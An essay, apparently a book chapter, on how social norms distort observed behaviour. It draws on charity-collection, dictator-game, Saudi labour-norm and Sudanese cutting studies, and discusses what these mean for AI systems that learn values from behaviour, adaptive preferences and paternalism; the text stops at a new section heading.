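Between April and October 2008, paid collectors visited 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. Some were collecting for La Rabida, a popular local children's hospital, and others for a little-known hurricane research centre in another state. One group of households got no warning. A second group found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, and nearly all of these flyers gave the hour of the visit. For a third group, the flyer also had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed, and collectors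 didn't knock if the box was ticked.

Without a flyer, about 41 per cent of households opened the door and 6 per cent gave something. The flyers changed these figures by the following numbers of percentage points, after adjustment for the day, the collector and the neighbourhood:

| | Flyer | Flyer with a box |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | −3.9 | −9.7 |
| Gave anything | −0.1 | −2.0 |
| Gave $10 or less | −0.3 | −1.9 |
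| Gave more than $10 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

On balance, people who knew a collector was coming avoided the visit. The plain flyer hardly changed giving, which DellaVigna and colleagues attribute to two opposite effects, with some keen givers making sure to be home and some reluctant ones making sure to be out. The box let people avoid the visit with almost no effort, and 10 to 12 per cent of households ticked it. Giving then fell, nearly all of it in small gifts, the kind people might make to get through an awkward moment.

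The evidence from giving is weaker than the evidence from door opening. Before the adjustment, households with a box gave to La Rabida slightly more often than households without a flyer. The adjustment was necessary because the researchers had not run every condition in every period, but even with it, the fall for La Rabida alone was not statistically significant. The model also predicts that people who open the door when they could have ticked a box will be especially willing to give. In the experiment, they gave slightly less often than people who had no warning, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

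DellaVigna and colleagues considered two other reasons people might avoid a collector. The flyers might have made the charities look less reputable, but that should have reduced large gifts too. Or people might have liked the charity but disliked talking to strangers. Those people could have sent money instead, yet only one of the 7,668 households did, giving $25. Some may have meant to and forgotten, but with so few donations sent, it is unlikely that many people wanted to give and were only avoiding the conversation.

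### The price of saying no

To express in dollars how unpleasant people find it to refuse, the researchers needed to know more than how far door opening fell. They also needed to know how much a given sum affects people's willingness to be home, so they sent surveyors to another 11,900 households and varied the length of the survey, the payment and the notice. From the combined data they estimated that someone who notices a flyer becomes 4 percentage points more likely to open the door for each dollar the visit is worth to them, and 4 points less likely for each dollar they would pay to avoid it.

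The researchers estimated that refusing La Rabida in person had a social pressure cost of $3.75. At that cost, someone who has seen the flyer and expects to refuse should be 15 percentage points less likely to open the door. Only about a third of households seem to have noticed and remembered the flyer, so the average fall would be about 5 points, close to what the researchers observed. The estimated cost of refusing the hurricane centre was $1.44, but this estimate was only marginally significant. Under other assumptions about how generosity varies between people, the estimate for La Rabida ranged from $2.42 to $5.00. A version of the model with no social pressure fitted the data far worse, because in that version nobody has a reason to tick the opt-out box.

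According to these estimates, about three-quarters of La Rabida's donors would have given something without any pressure, but only about half were better off for having been asked. Many of the rest would happily have given, say, $2 but felt obliged to give $5. A learner that inferred from each gift that the donor welcomed the request would be wrong for about half of the donors.

It would also miss the effect on people who refused, who far outnumbered the donors. A visit for La Rabida left the average household $1.10 worse off, counting households where people were out. The visit raised an average of 72 cents, or 24 cents after the collector's wages, so each dollar the hospital kept would have to do more than four dollars' worth of good to make up for the households' losses. For the hurricane centre, the average loss was only 44 cents, because people found that charity easier to refuse, but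 the donations did not cover the wages. With a box on the flyer, the model predicts that the loss per household for La Rabida would fall to 56 cents and that the hospital would keep slightly more money, because collectors would waste less time and keen givers could still arrange to be in.

We can learn little from these estimates about how much people dislike a charity when they refuse to give. Someone who is indifferent to La Rabida and someone who loathes it will both avoid the collector if they can and refuse if they answer the door. When DellaVigna and colleagues allowed for outright hostility in their model, it fitted equally well and the estimated cost of refusing hardly changed.

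### Paying people to predict each other's judgments

The door experiment infers social pressure from what people do to avoid it. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, instead measured a norm before looking at behaviour. They described a choice to 199 people and asked them to rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Krupka and Weber then picked one action at random and paid a bonus to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in the session. Participants had to predict others' ratings to earn the bonus, so they had little reason to report a personal opinion they thought was unusual.

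The choices were versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide $10 with a stranger. In the standard version, the decider starts with all the money and can give some away. In the "bully" version, each person starts with $5 and the decider can give or take. Both versions allow exactly the same final divisions, but the ratings differed. They run from −1 to 1:

| Decider's and stranger's final shares | Standard version | Bully version |
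|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Krupka and Weber predicted from these ratings that more people would divide the money equally in the bully version, and that those who didn't would be more likely to take everything. They then had 106 other people make the decision with real money. Leaving out the few who gave away more than half, 37 per cent divided the money equally in the bully version and 17 per cent in the standard one. Among people who kept more than half, 52 per cent kept everything in the bully version and 40 per cent in the standard one.

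To estimate how much the norm mattered, they used a reward with two parts:

total reward = β × money received + γ × appropriateness rating

The estimates of β and γ imply that people would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. Data from an earlier experiment by other researchers gave almost the same figure, but in a game with only $5 at stake it was $2.67. A learner therefore couldn't assume that people trade money for norms at the same rate everywhere.

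Both versions offered the same divisions of money, so a preference for certain divisions can't explain why behaviour changed between them. But people may personally object to taking what someone else already has. In that case, γ combines a wish to conform to the norm with private agreement with it, and the ratings alone can't separate the two.

There is good evidence that the ratings reflect what people think a group expects. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) found much the same ratings whether deciders, recipients or people with no stake in the game gave them. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to tipping and punctuality, whose norms differ between countries. According to Krupka and Weber, students born abroad gave different ratings when they had to match Americans than when they had to match people from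 their home country, though their own tastes had presumably not changed between the two tasks.

A learner could use such ratings when behaviour alone cannot separate preference from compliance with a norm. In the strict and relaxed kitchens, for example, the cooks' ratings could show how strongly each group disapproved of eating leftovers, as long as the norm cost rises in step with the ratings. The ratings would not show what the cooks privately think of the norm, because cooks who all wrongly believe that the others approve of it would still match each other's answers and collect the bonus.

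### When staying away is hard to interpret

The door experiment suggests that a learner should record how people come to be in a situation as well as what they do there. If someone is cheerful at office parties but volunteers for the late shift whenever one is due, the volunteering is better evidence of what they want than the cheerfulness. Designers could also give people an easy, private way to opt out and see who uses it. Opting out has to be very easy, since giving fell only when households could refuse the visit by ticking a box.

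But people sometimes avoid things that tempt them. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston. Some of the bell ringers stayed silent and others said "please give today". With a bell ringer at only one door, the spoken request raised the number of givers by 55 per cent. It also led nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door to choose another, while hardly anyone avoided a silent bell ringer. (The researchers had overlooked a side door and had to infer some of this avoidance from missing traffic, but later counts with no bell ringers present supported the inference.)

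Andreoni and colleagues suggest that many of the avoiders were generous people who knew that a request would move them to give more than they had planned. They compare these shoppers to someone who likes chocolate cake but stays away from it. Other shoppers may have used the same side door because they intended to refuse and wanted to escape the guilt. A learner can conclude that both kinds of shopper preferred not to be asked, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither cared about the charity.

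People can also feel guilty when no one is watching. DellaVigna and colleagues assume that avoiding a collector has no social penalty, but Krupka and Weber's ratings suggest that it might. In one version of the dictator game, the decider could skip the game and leave with $10, and the stranger would never know about it. Participants rated this at −0.07, much better than playing and keeping everything (−0.82) but well below an equal split. On the estimated weights, the difference between those first two ratings is worth about $2 to the decider. If people also feel some guilt about hiding from a collector, the $3.75 measures only how much worse refusing is than hiding, and the full pressure to give is greater.

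Complete anonymity doesn't remove a norm's influence either. Krupka and Weber's deciders divided the money between two envelopes in a hallway, so nobody could find out what each had given, and the ratings still predicted their choices. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) had people move a circle across a screen while their earnings shrank. The stated rule was to wait at a red light. Nobody enforced it and breaking it harmed no one, yet 70 per cent of participants waited. Among those who first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost them, 58 per cent did. Obeying cost people about half of what they could have earned, so few can have waited because they enjoyed it. Some may have been deferring to the experimenters, who set the rule, but a learner that treated private behaviour as free of norms would have misread most of the participants.

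Many norms are also much harder to avoid than a doorstep collection. If the trouble of avoiding the collector made Tom worse off by 2, he would put up with the visit, which makes him worse off by only 1.2, and he would again be indistinguishable from Rosa. Someone who dislikes a norm about what to wear in public can avoid it only by staying indoors, which few people will do because of an uncomfortable collar.

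People can also face sanctions for avoiding a situation. Households that tick the box let the collector, and perhaps the neighbours, know that they don't want to be asked. Enough people ticked it to suggest that they weren't very worried about this. But someone who skips a relative's funeral because they can't bear the expected display of grief will usually offend the family more than someone who attends and doesn't cry. Most relatives will therefore attend, so attendance will reveal very little about who wanted to be there.

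## Women's work in Saudi Arabia: a norm with little private support

Even when people can't avoid a norm, researchers can ask them anonymously for their opinion of it. Krupka and Weber's ratings measured what people thought the group expected but not what they privately believed. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured both in Saudi Arabia and compared them. By custom, Saudi husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives took jobs. In the researchers' national survey in early 2018, 43 per cent of young married men said their wife was working, but only 4 per cent said she worked outside the home.

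### What the men thought and what they guessed

In October 2017, 500 married men aged 18 to 35 met at a hotel in Riyadh in groups of about 30. Each group came from one part of the city, and the average man knew 15 of the 29 others in his group. The men used their phones to say whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. They then guessed how many of the others had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card.

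Of the men, 87 per cent agreed with the statement. On average, they guessed that 63 per cent did, and 72 per cent of them guessed too low.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, a term that dates from a 1931 study of students and also fits Bicchieri's group of silent dissenters. Strictly, it applies only if most people wrongly believe that most others disagree with them. The researchers also cite a related idea from the economist Timur Kuran, who in 1995 used "preference falsification" to mean misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of what is socially acceptable. Preference falsification by individuals can sustain pluralistic ignorance in a group, because people who hide their opinions give others misleading evidence.

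The median guess in the hotel was 67 per cent, so most of the men there knew that a majority agreed and only underestimated its size, which does not meet the strict definition of pluralistic ignorance. But months later, men who had not seen the results guessed that only 44 per cent of their neighbours would agree.

The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment in their national survey of about 1,500 men. Half the men saw three statements about the labour market, and the other half saw the same three plus the one about women. Each man reported only how many statements he agreed with, so nobody had to reveal which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the share who agreed with the extra statement, and it came to 80 per cent. When the researchers asked men directly, 82 per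 cent agreed, so dishonest answers are unlikely to explain the high support.

But a man can think women should be allowed to work outside the home without wanting his own wife to do it. The survey found that most of the men did not endorse the restriction, though it did not measure the personal reward that each man, or his wife, would get from her working outside the home.

### Correcting the guesses

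Half the men in the hotel then saw charts of how their own group had answered. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would email her openings for jobs outside the home. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men and got usable answers from 381.

| | Did not see the results | Saw the results |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up | 23.5% | 32.0% |
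| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign her up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. The later figures come from husbands' reports, and the job service may have prompted some of the applications. Still, the men who had seen the results also gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support months later, so the correction seems to have lasted.

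If misjudging other men's views had been holding these men back, the charts should have had the largest effect on those who had guessed too low. Sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 per cent among men who had not overestimated support, and fell slightly, from 31 to 28 per cent, among those who had. This fits the explanation, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

About two-thirds of the men who saw the charts still took the gift card. Some of their wives may have been happy with the work they had or may not have wanted a job. Some of the men may have feared criticism from the minority who disagreed, and others may have supported women's right to work in principle but not for their own household.

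Bursztyn and colleagues also ran an experiment in which women made the choice. In early 2020, a Saudi survey company offered 291 women a day's work, phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls. The mall job paid 20 per cent more, and the company covered transport. Half the women first heard that 82 per cent of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home. Of the women who heard this, 33 per cent chose the mall job, compared with 18 per cent of the others. The information also raised the share who chose the mall job and turned up for it from 15 to 27 per cent.

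The researchers suspect that these misperceptions persist because men rarely discuss the subject. In another survey, 59 per cent of men said they discussed it rarely or very rarely with male friends and relatives. Men who discussed it very rarely underestimated support by about 40 percentage points, while those who discussed it very often underestimated it by about 4. But the misperception may also cause the silence, since a man who expects disapproval has a reason to keep quiet.

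### Where the pattern holds and where it doesn't

*How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 66,214 people in 60 countries. In every country, most people agreed that women should be free to work outside the home, from 61 per cent in Pakistan to almost everyone in the United States. But people in every country underestimated this support, by an average of 21 percentage points. They underestimated men's support by 29 points and women's by 13.

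By contrast, when the survey asked whether governments and companies should give women priority for leadership positions, people in 20 countries, including Poland and the Czech Republic, overestimated support. On both questions, people tended to overestimate whichever view was in the minority. Bursztyn and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including media coverage that gives both sides equal space and people's tendency to guess near the middle when they are unsure. A guess near the middle will be too low when true support is 90 per cent and too high when it is 30 per cent, so underestimated support does not prove that people are hiding their opinions.

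Women working outside the home have less support in rural Bangladesh than in Saudi Arabia. Iversen, Barooah and colleagues (2026), in *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?*, interviewed men and women from 903 households in 50 villages. More than 90 per cent of both approved of the wife running a business from home, but only 41 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women approved of her working outside it. For selling fish in the local market, approval fell to 17 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women.

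On average, the men guessed that 50 per cent of other men would approve of women working outside the home, which was too high. Most of the error came from men who approved and overestimated how many others agreed with them, a bias psychologists call false consensus. Iversen and colleagues conclude that correcting beliefs would do little good in these villages. It might even do harm, because supporters would learn that they had fewer allies than they thought.

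The wording of the questions may explain part of the contrast with Riyadh. The villagers answered questions about themselves or their own wives, whereas the Saudi men answered questions about women in general. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, also suggests that the results depend on what is asked. The students underestimated support for women's work much as the men in the hotel had, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about how this work affects the family.

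### What a learner would record in Riyadh

Suppose an employment service had trained an IRL program on the Riyadh households' choices before the men came to the hotel. When the researchers later asked about that time, 61 per cent of the men said their wives had been working, but only about 8 per cent said their wives had worked outside the home. Without a term for norms, the program would infer that these families value a wife's earnings but strongly dislike her leaving home to earn them.

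The mall experiment gives a rough estimate of the size of this mistake. Among women who were not told about men's support, 18 per cent chose the mall job. If we treat the women as a single chooser who follows the softmax rule with σ at 1, that share implies a total reward of −1.5 for the mall job, relative to working from home. The figure for women who were told is −0.7. The company assigned the information at random, so the two groups should have had similar tastes. About 0.8 of the apparent dislike, give or take 0.3, therefore came from what the women believed about other people, unless the information also changed what they wanted. The remaining 0.7 could be real dislike of the mall job or pressure that the information did not address, such as the opinions of older relatives.

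A better program might detect that many households avoid the same jobs and flag a norm as a possible cause. It could still wrongly record that Saudi families value keeping women at home. Many of the men made a similar mistake by underestimating other men's support for women working outside the home.

The program would also have to determine whose preference it had learned. Suppose a husband would like his wife to work outside the home, which gives him a personal reward of +1, but he expects disapproval, which has a reward of −3. If he decides alone, the total reward is −2 and she takes such a job with probability 0.12. Her wishes can't be inferred from the couple's choices, because that probability is the same whether her own reward from the job is +2 or −2. If the service attributes those choices to her because she is the jobseeker, it will record his total reward of −2 as hers.

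Real husbands presumably give some weight to what their wives want, but the record would still mix two people's wishes. In a 2010–2011 survey that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, 92 per cent of Saudi women and 77 per cent of men agreed that a married woman could work outside the home if she wished.

Advice based on this record could help keep the norm in place. Only 18 per cent of the women chose the mall job without the information about men's support, so a service that knew nothing else about a woman would predict that she would choose to work from home. If it offered each woman only the job it expected her to choose, it would never offer the mall job, even though a third of the women chose it once they knew what men thought. Its later records would show every woman working from home, which would seem to confirm its predictions.

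The service could also mislead people with true statements. Suppose a husband asks the service whether others would mind if his wife worked outside the home, and learns that only 4 per cent of men like him have wives who do. He may well conclude that others would disapprove. The charts in the hotel had the opposite effect because they showed men's opinions instead of their behaviour. If the husband then keeps his wife at home, both his neighbours and the service will have one more example of apparent agreement with the norm.

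### Learning a group's values from onions

The employment service is imaginary, but in the onion-sharing study, Oliveira and colleagues propose that AI systems learn a community's values by observing its members, as a child does. Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington (2025) that a company could fine-tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there.

To learn these values, the researchers collected 2,958 recordings of what players did after picking up an onion. In 476 of them, the player put it on the sharing counter. Each group's reward function depended on facts such as where the player stood and who had an onion. For the donation task, the researchers relabelled "other agent has onion" as "other agent has the resource" and kept the learned values. If having the resource oneself was worth 1, the other agent having it was worth 0.27 in the function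 learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants. The program using the function learned from Latino participants donated more often.

The program's inputs described only the kitchen, so it could not distinguish players who enjoyed sharing from those who felt obliged to answer the other cook's calls for help. The researchers could have looked for a difference by removing these calls in some rounds or asking players what they thought others would expect.

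The researchers note that gender may also have influenced sharing, so the difference between the groups may not be entirely cultural. Women made up 78 per cent of the White participants and 52 per cent of the Latino ones.

A program that mistakes politeness for generosity may do little harm, but Oliveira and colleagues warn that the same method could learn prejudice and discrimination where these are common. They suggest adding filters against behaviour that is discriminatory or that violates the law or principles of the society where the system operates. A filter based on a society's own principles could let an oppressive norm through if people consider the norm one of those principles. A filter against discrimination would stop a system from steering women towards working at home only if its designers had already recognised this as discrimination rather than as something families value.

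Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) fine-tuned language models on role-played conversations meant to capture a culture's implicit norms, and report that this improved the models' alignment with cultural values. Where most people privately reject a norm, however, learning it better could make a model less accurate about their values.

### Cutting in Sudan

Research on female genital cutting in Sudan shows why it would be a mistake to generalize from the Saudi results and have a learner assume that people who follow a harmful norm secretly oppose it. Cutting has no documented health benefits and can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and death. An influential account holds that families are trapped, because each one cuts its daughters so that they can marry into other families that do the same.

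Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, set out this account as a game. Families that cut want cut wives for their sons, and families that don't cut want uncut ones. A marriage brings a family a benefit b and happens only if both families have the same practice, while cutting has a cost c. If a share p of families cut and families meet at random, the expected payoffs are

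cutting: pb − c

not cutting: (1 − p)b

Cutting and not cutting are worth the same to a family when the share of families that cut is p = (b + c)/(2b). With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2, this is 60 per cent. If 70 per cent of families cut, cutting is worth 5 and not cutting is worth 3, so more families will cut until they all do. Every family then gets 8, although they would all get 10 if nobody cut. Development agencies have spent millions of dollars on programmes based on this idea, which persuade many families to give up cutting at the same time and declare it publicly.

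If the account is right, either nearly all families in a community will cut their daughters or nearly none will. Efferson and colleagues tested this in 2013 with about 2,300 girls starting primary school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Families there put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. The researchers photographed the girls' feet, and doctors asked the girls about cutting during the usual school medical examination.

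In one community, all the girls had been cut. Rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating communities that cut from those that didn't. Families that cut their daughters often lived next door to families that did not.

The researchers also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which measures how readily people link something with positive or negative words. If the communities contained two opposing norms, the scores should have formed two clusters, one favouring cut girls and one favouring uncut girls, but they formed only one. Communities with more cutting tended to have more positive associations with cut girls, with a correlation of about 0.5. The practice therefore varied at least partly with private attitudes, although people may have acquired those attitudes by growing up where cutting was common.

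These results count against the idea that the need to coordinate keeps whole communities cutting, but they do not rule out social pressure. Efferson and colleagues stress that every community had some families who said they would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. Some families may also cut because they fear their neighbours' disapproval, whatever the effect on marriage. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms* models both social penalties and the value people place on each practice, and applies the model to cutting in Somalia.

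Other families may cut because they believe that their religion demands it or that it makes women feminine. Vogt told the University of Zurich that such families have important private reasons unrelated to being like their neighbours, so a public declaration might have little effect on them. A learner that assumed they secretly opposed cutting would be wrong about what they want. If it instead assumed that every family valued cutting, it would misjudge any that cut only under pressure. It would need evidence about each family, because two neighbours could cut for different reasons.

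Even an accurate record of a family's values would describe only the adults' values. The girls in the study were about six years old, and those who had been cut had usually been cut that summer or earlier. Their parents' choices aren't evidence of what the girls wanted, just as a Saudi husband's choices aren't evidence of what his wife wanted.

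## When people have absorbed the norm: whether a separate preference remains

Some of the girls in Gezira may grow up to approve of cutting, and would honestly say so if a researcher asked. They would then have internalised the norm, meaning they follow it from their own motivation, even when nobody would notice a breach. In earlier examples, people behaved differently in private, went out before a collector called, or told researchers something they wouldn't tell a neighbour. A learner may find none of these differences in someone who has internalised a norm.

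Take a woman called Mira, who never goes out alone. She grew up in a town where women go out only with a relative. She would behave the same way if nobody could see her, and she says she prefers it. Suppose that staying in is worth 0 to her and that the neighbours' disapproval makes going out alone worse by 2. At least three histories fit what she does:

- She would have disliked going out alone wherever she grew up, so its personal reward is −2.
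- She would enjoy it, with a personal reward of +1, but she would feel guilty anywhere, and the guilt takes away 3.
- Her upbringing left her disliking the idea, so its personal reward is −2, but it would have been +1 if she had grown up elsewhere.

The softmax rule with σ at 1 gives these chances of her going out alone:

| | Always disliked it | Enjoys it but feels guilty | Learned to dislike it |
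|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours watching | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nobody watching | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| After moving to a town where nobody minds | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| If she had grown up without the norm | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Privacy and moving away both remove the neighbours' disapproval, leaving a total reward of −2 in every column, which a learner would record as a personal dislike. The learner could identify the guilty woman by asking whether she would enjoy a walk if there were nothing wrong with it. But the first and third women would differ only if they had had a different childhood. In Tan and Ong's Fully Connected model, a norm can change what people want, so the model allows for the third column, but it can't show which column Mira belongs in.

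A common way of detecting norms also fails when people have absorbed them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI agents could identify norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain, which is roughly how the learner on the apple farm worked. If every woman in Mira's town had come to dislike going out alone, their desires would fully explain their behaviour, so the method would miss the norm where people had absorbed it most thoroughly.

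### Preferences as a product of upbringing

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) argues that preferences don't exist before social life, so they can't be recovered by removing social influence. It models a person as something like a language model that has learned from its culture. The person chooses by completing a pattern, in effect working out what someone like them would usually do in that situation.

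In one example, somebody sees an apple and a banana. If they remember liking apples, they will probably eat the apple. If they also remember that apples are forbidden, they are less likely to eat it. At this stage the rule is explicit and affects the person only when they recall it. With enough repetition, the pattern moves from memory into the equivalent of the model's weights. The person then follows the rule automatically and may be unable to state it.

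On this account, a liking has much the same origin as an absorbed rule. Someone who thinks of themselves as a rock fan concluded this from past experiences and from the groups they belong to. Leibo and colleagues criticise IRL for assuming a fixed reward function, which makes it hard to describe a person who moves on from rock to electronic music.

This is a serious challenge to the last row of the table. The 0.73 is the figure for a woman with Mira's genes but a different upbringing. That woman's parents and friends would have taught her things too, perhaps that a grown woman should manage by herself, and it isn't obvious why their lessons should count as neutral. There may be no fact about what Mira would want if nobody had taught her anything.

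Some of her wants may still be less social than others. The Hadza, Dani, Pakistani and Scottish participants in Kowal and colleagues' study ranked smells in much the same order, so upbringing probably affects a dislike of the smell of fish less than a dislike of walking alone. Leibo and colleagues also argue that their theory is simpler than ones that assume a reward function, because it can reproduce the same behaviour with fewer assumptions. But that gives little reason to think stable likings don't exist, because the theory can reproduce almost any behaviour.

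Their distinction between explicit and absorbed norms remains useful, because a woman who has to remind herself of a rule is in a different position from one who never thinks of going out. They also define a test for whether someone is following a convention: replace the person's memories of one action with memories of another and check whether the behaviour changes. An experimenter can replace a simulated agent's memories, but not Mira's.

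The theory doesn't require norms to be fair or efficient, so it can explain how an unjust norm lasts. An earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), discusses "pathological appropriateness". Societies that practised slavery, for example, considered it appropriate. In a more ordinary example, women volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks more often than men, and people ask them to more often. The paper proposes relying on compromise, toleration and AI systems that communities can customise, instead of looking for values that everybody shares. Individuals could adjust their own systems within limits set by larger groups. That might keep the peace between Mira's town and its neighbours, but if the town sets the limits on her assistant, it will follow the town's norm whether or not she agrees with it.

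### When a want counts for less

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people form by adjusting to limited options. Jon Elster's example, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), is the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster meant an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. On this account, whether to trust a want depends on how it formed.

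Mira's case shows the limits of that test. The fox wanted the grapes first, but someone who learned as a small child that women don't go out alone may never have wanted to. The test can also flag harmless wants. A footballer may come to love coaching partly because they weren't good enough to play professionally, and nobody would think that love deserved less weight.

Another test is whether the want would survive reflection. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss aligning AI with what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder. The test works well when a preference depends on a factual mistake. If Mira stays in because she wrongly believes the streets are dangerous, better information might change her mind. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when oppressive surroundings have changed someone's preferences, the new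 ones needn't be any more or less informed than the old.

Leibo and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that absorbed norms change through repetition, not reflection. They cite experiments by Kahan and colleagues in which people had to interpret figures about whether a gun ban reduced crime. Participants who were good with numbers were sometimes better at explaining away an answer that conflicted with their politics. If Mira reflects, she may return with better arguments for staying in, and an assistant couldn't tell whether she had thought deeply about what she wants or had only become better at defending it.

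A third test is how the want affects the person's life. Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought that abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. Later she left, developed firm views about her bodily integrity and spent much of her time helping other women report violence to the police. Her case doesn't settle whether reflection or repetition changes people, because her way of life changed along with her opinions.

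Vasanti's case does show that someone can absorb part of a norm. She always disliked being hurt, but she lacked the idea that her husband was violating her rights. A program that learned from her staying would have inferred that she found the marriage acceptable, and asking her whether a wife should put up with such things might have confirmed it. She would have answered differently if asked whether it hurt. A learner should therefore ask people separately what something is like for them and whether they think it is right.

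Nussbaum judges such wants against a list of things that everyone should be able to do, including moving freely from place to place. Mira could stay in every day and still meet this standard, provided she could go out if she chose. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), combines two of these tests. A preference is suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and if there is reason to think that better conditions would change it. Khader treats this suspicion as a reason to talk to the person, not as a final verdict.

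The flourishing test is the most useful of the three for Mira, because it doesn't depend on reconstructing her childhood or on her arguments. But somebody has to decide what flourishing includes, and Mira's neighbours would include different things.

### Norms people could accept and norms they enforce

Doubts like these have led some researchers to stop treating preferences as the target for AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) warns that a system that responds to adaptive preferences will act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) adds that a system aligned with people's preferences defends a society's worst habits fluently and with authority. It proposes holding AI to a minimum standard that works against such preferences.

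Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. The norms for an assistant would differ from those for a self-driving car. Where real negotiation isn't possible, designers could ask what people would agree to, and the result should be one that none of them could reasonably reject. A rule that confines women but not men seems reasonable to reject, so an assistant built this way would have no duty to uphold it.

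But Mira doesn't reject the rule, and she may defend it in a real negotiation. In a hypothetical one, the designers must decide whether to imagine her as she is or as she would be with another upbringing, which is the problem they were trying to avoid. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the people most directly affected by a harm could have more say, but this doesn't help when those people have absorbed the norm that harms them. Designers who follow the proposal can still reject the rule on the grounds that a person in Mira's position would have good reason to object, whether or not she does. They are then relying on a judgment about what is good for her, much as Nussbaum does.

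In the 2025 talk *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield argued that AI should adapt to the norms a society actually lives by instead of extracting people's preferences. An essay by Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes competent agents, which can predict what a community will punish and pursue their goals without getting punished, from compliant agents, which keep to the community's rules even when they could get away with breaking them. The essay measures compliance by "sanction regret", the number of punishable actions an agent takes beyond the number it would take if it followed the established rules.

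In Mira's town, an assistant could achieve a sanction regret of zero by never arranging for her to go out alone. The essay also proposes that AI agents help punish violations, for example by refusing to do business with people who break the law. If agents did this for every enforced norm, the assistant might boycott a taxi driver who had driven women travelling alone.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell don't intend this, because they are writing about democracies. They expect the institutions that settle a community's norms to respect the equal worth of its members and to answer to them. They also want agents to distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from an error. They note that American religious groups may shun members who dress immodestly but may not break federal anti-discrimination law. By analogy, Mira's neighbours could stop inviting her to dinner, but an employer couldn't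 refuse to hire her for coming to the interview alone. The proposal has much less to offer in a country where women have no say in the institutions that settle its norms.

Understanding a norm is valuable even where complying with it would be wrong, because an assistant that can't predict how the neighbours will react may get Mira into trouble. Wynn and colleagues caution that AI that can smoothly adopt a group's conventions could make deceptive conformity easier. But when someone privately rejects a dangerous norm, the most useful thing an assistant can do may be to help her look as if she accepts it.

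### The charge of paternalism

Mira has said what she wants, and a program that discounts her answer because of a theory about her childhood treats her as a child, as the norm may already have done. Every want has a social history, so designers could also use the theory to dismiss any preference they dislike. They will probably notice absorbed norms more readily in Mira's town than in their own. A woman there might reasonably wonder whether women elsewhere who won't leave the house without make-up have absorbed a norm too.

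One reply is that doubting a preference is different from overriding it. The assistant can do what Mira asks today while remaining unsure what she would want in another town or in ten years. Its doubt should affect what it offers and assumes, but should not lead it to book a taxi she has refused. Following her past behaviour can also take decisions away from her. If the assistant hides every event she would have to attend alone, it has made a choice for her without her knowledge.

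These replies work for offers, but an offer can become pressure if it is repeated. A friend who suggests the same walk every day for a year is nagging, and a machine can keep asking indefinitely. If Mira clearly refuses, the assistant should stop offering until she raises the subject or her circumstances change.

Her authority over her own life also doesn't extend to other people. If she asks for a reminder never to go out alone, the assistant can reasonably set one, but her sincerity is no reason to help her track her adult daughter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest that a good assistant serves one person's values but might refuse to harm others directly.

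### A pottery class on Thursday

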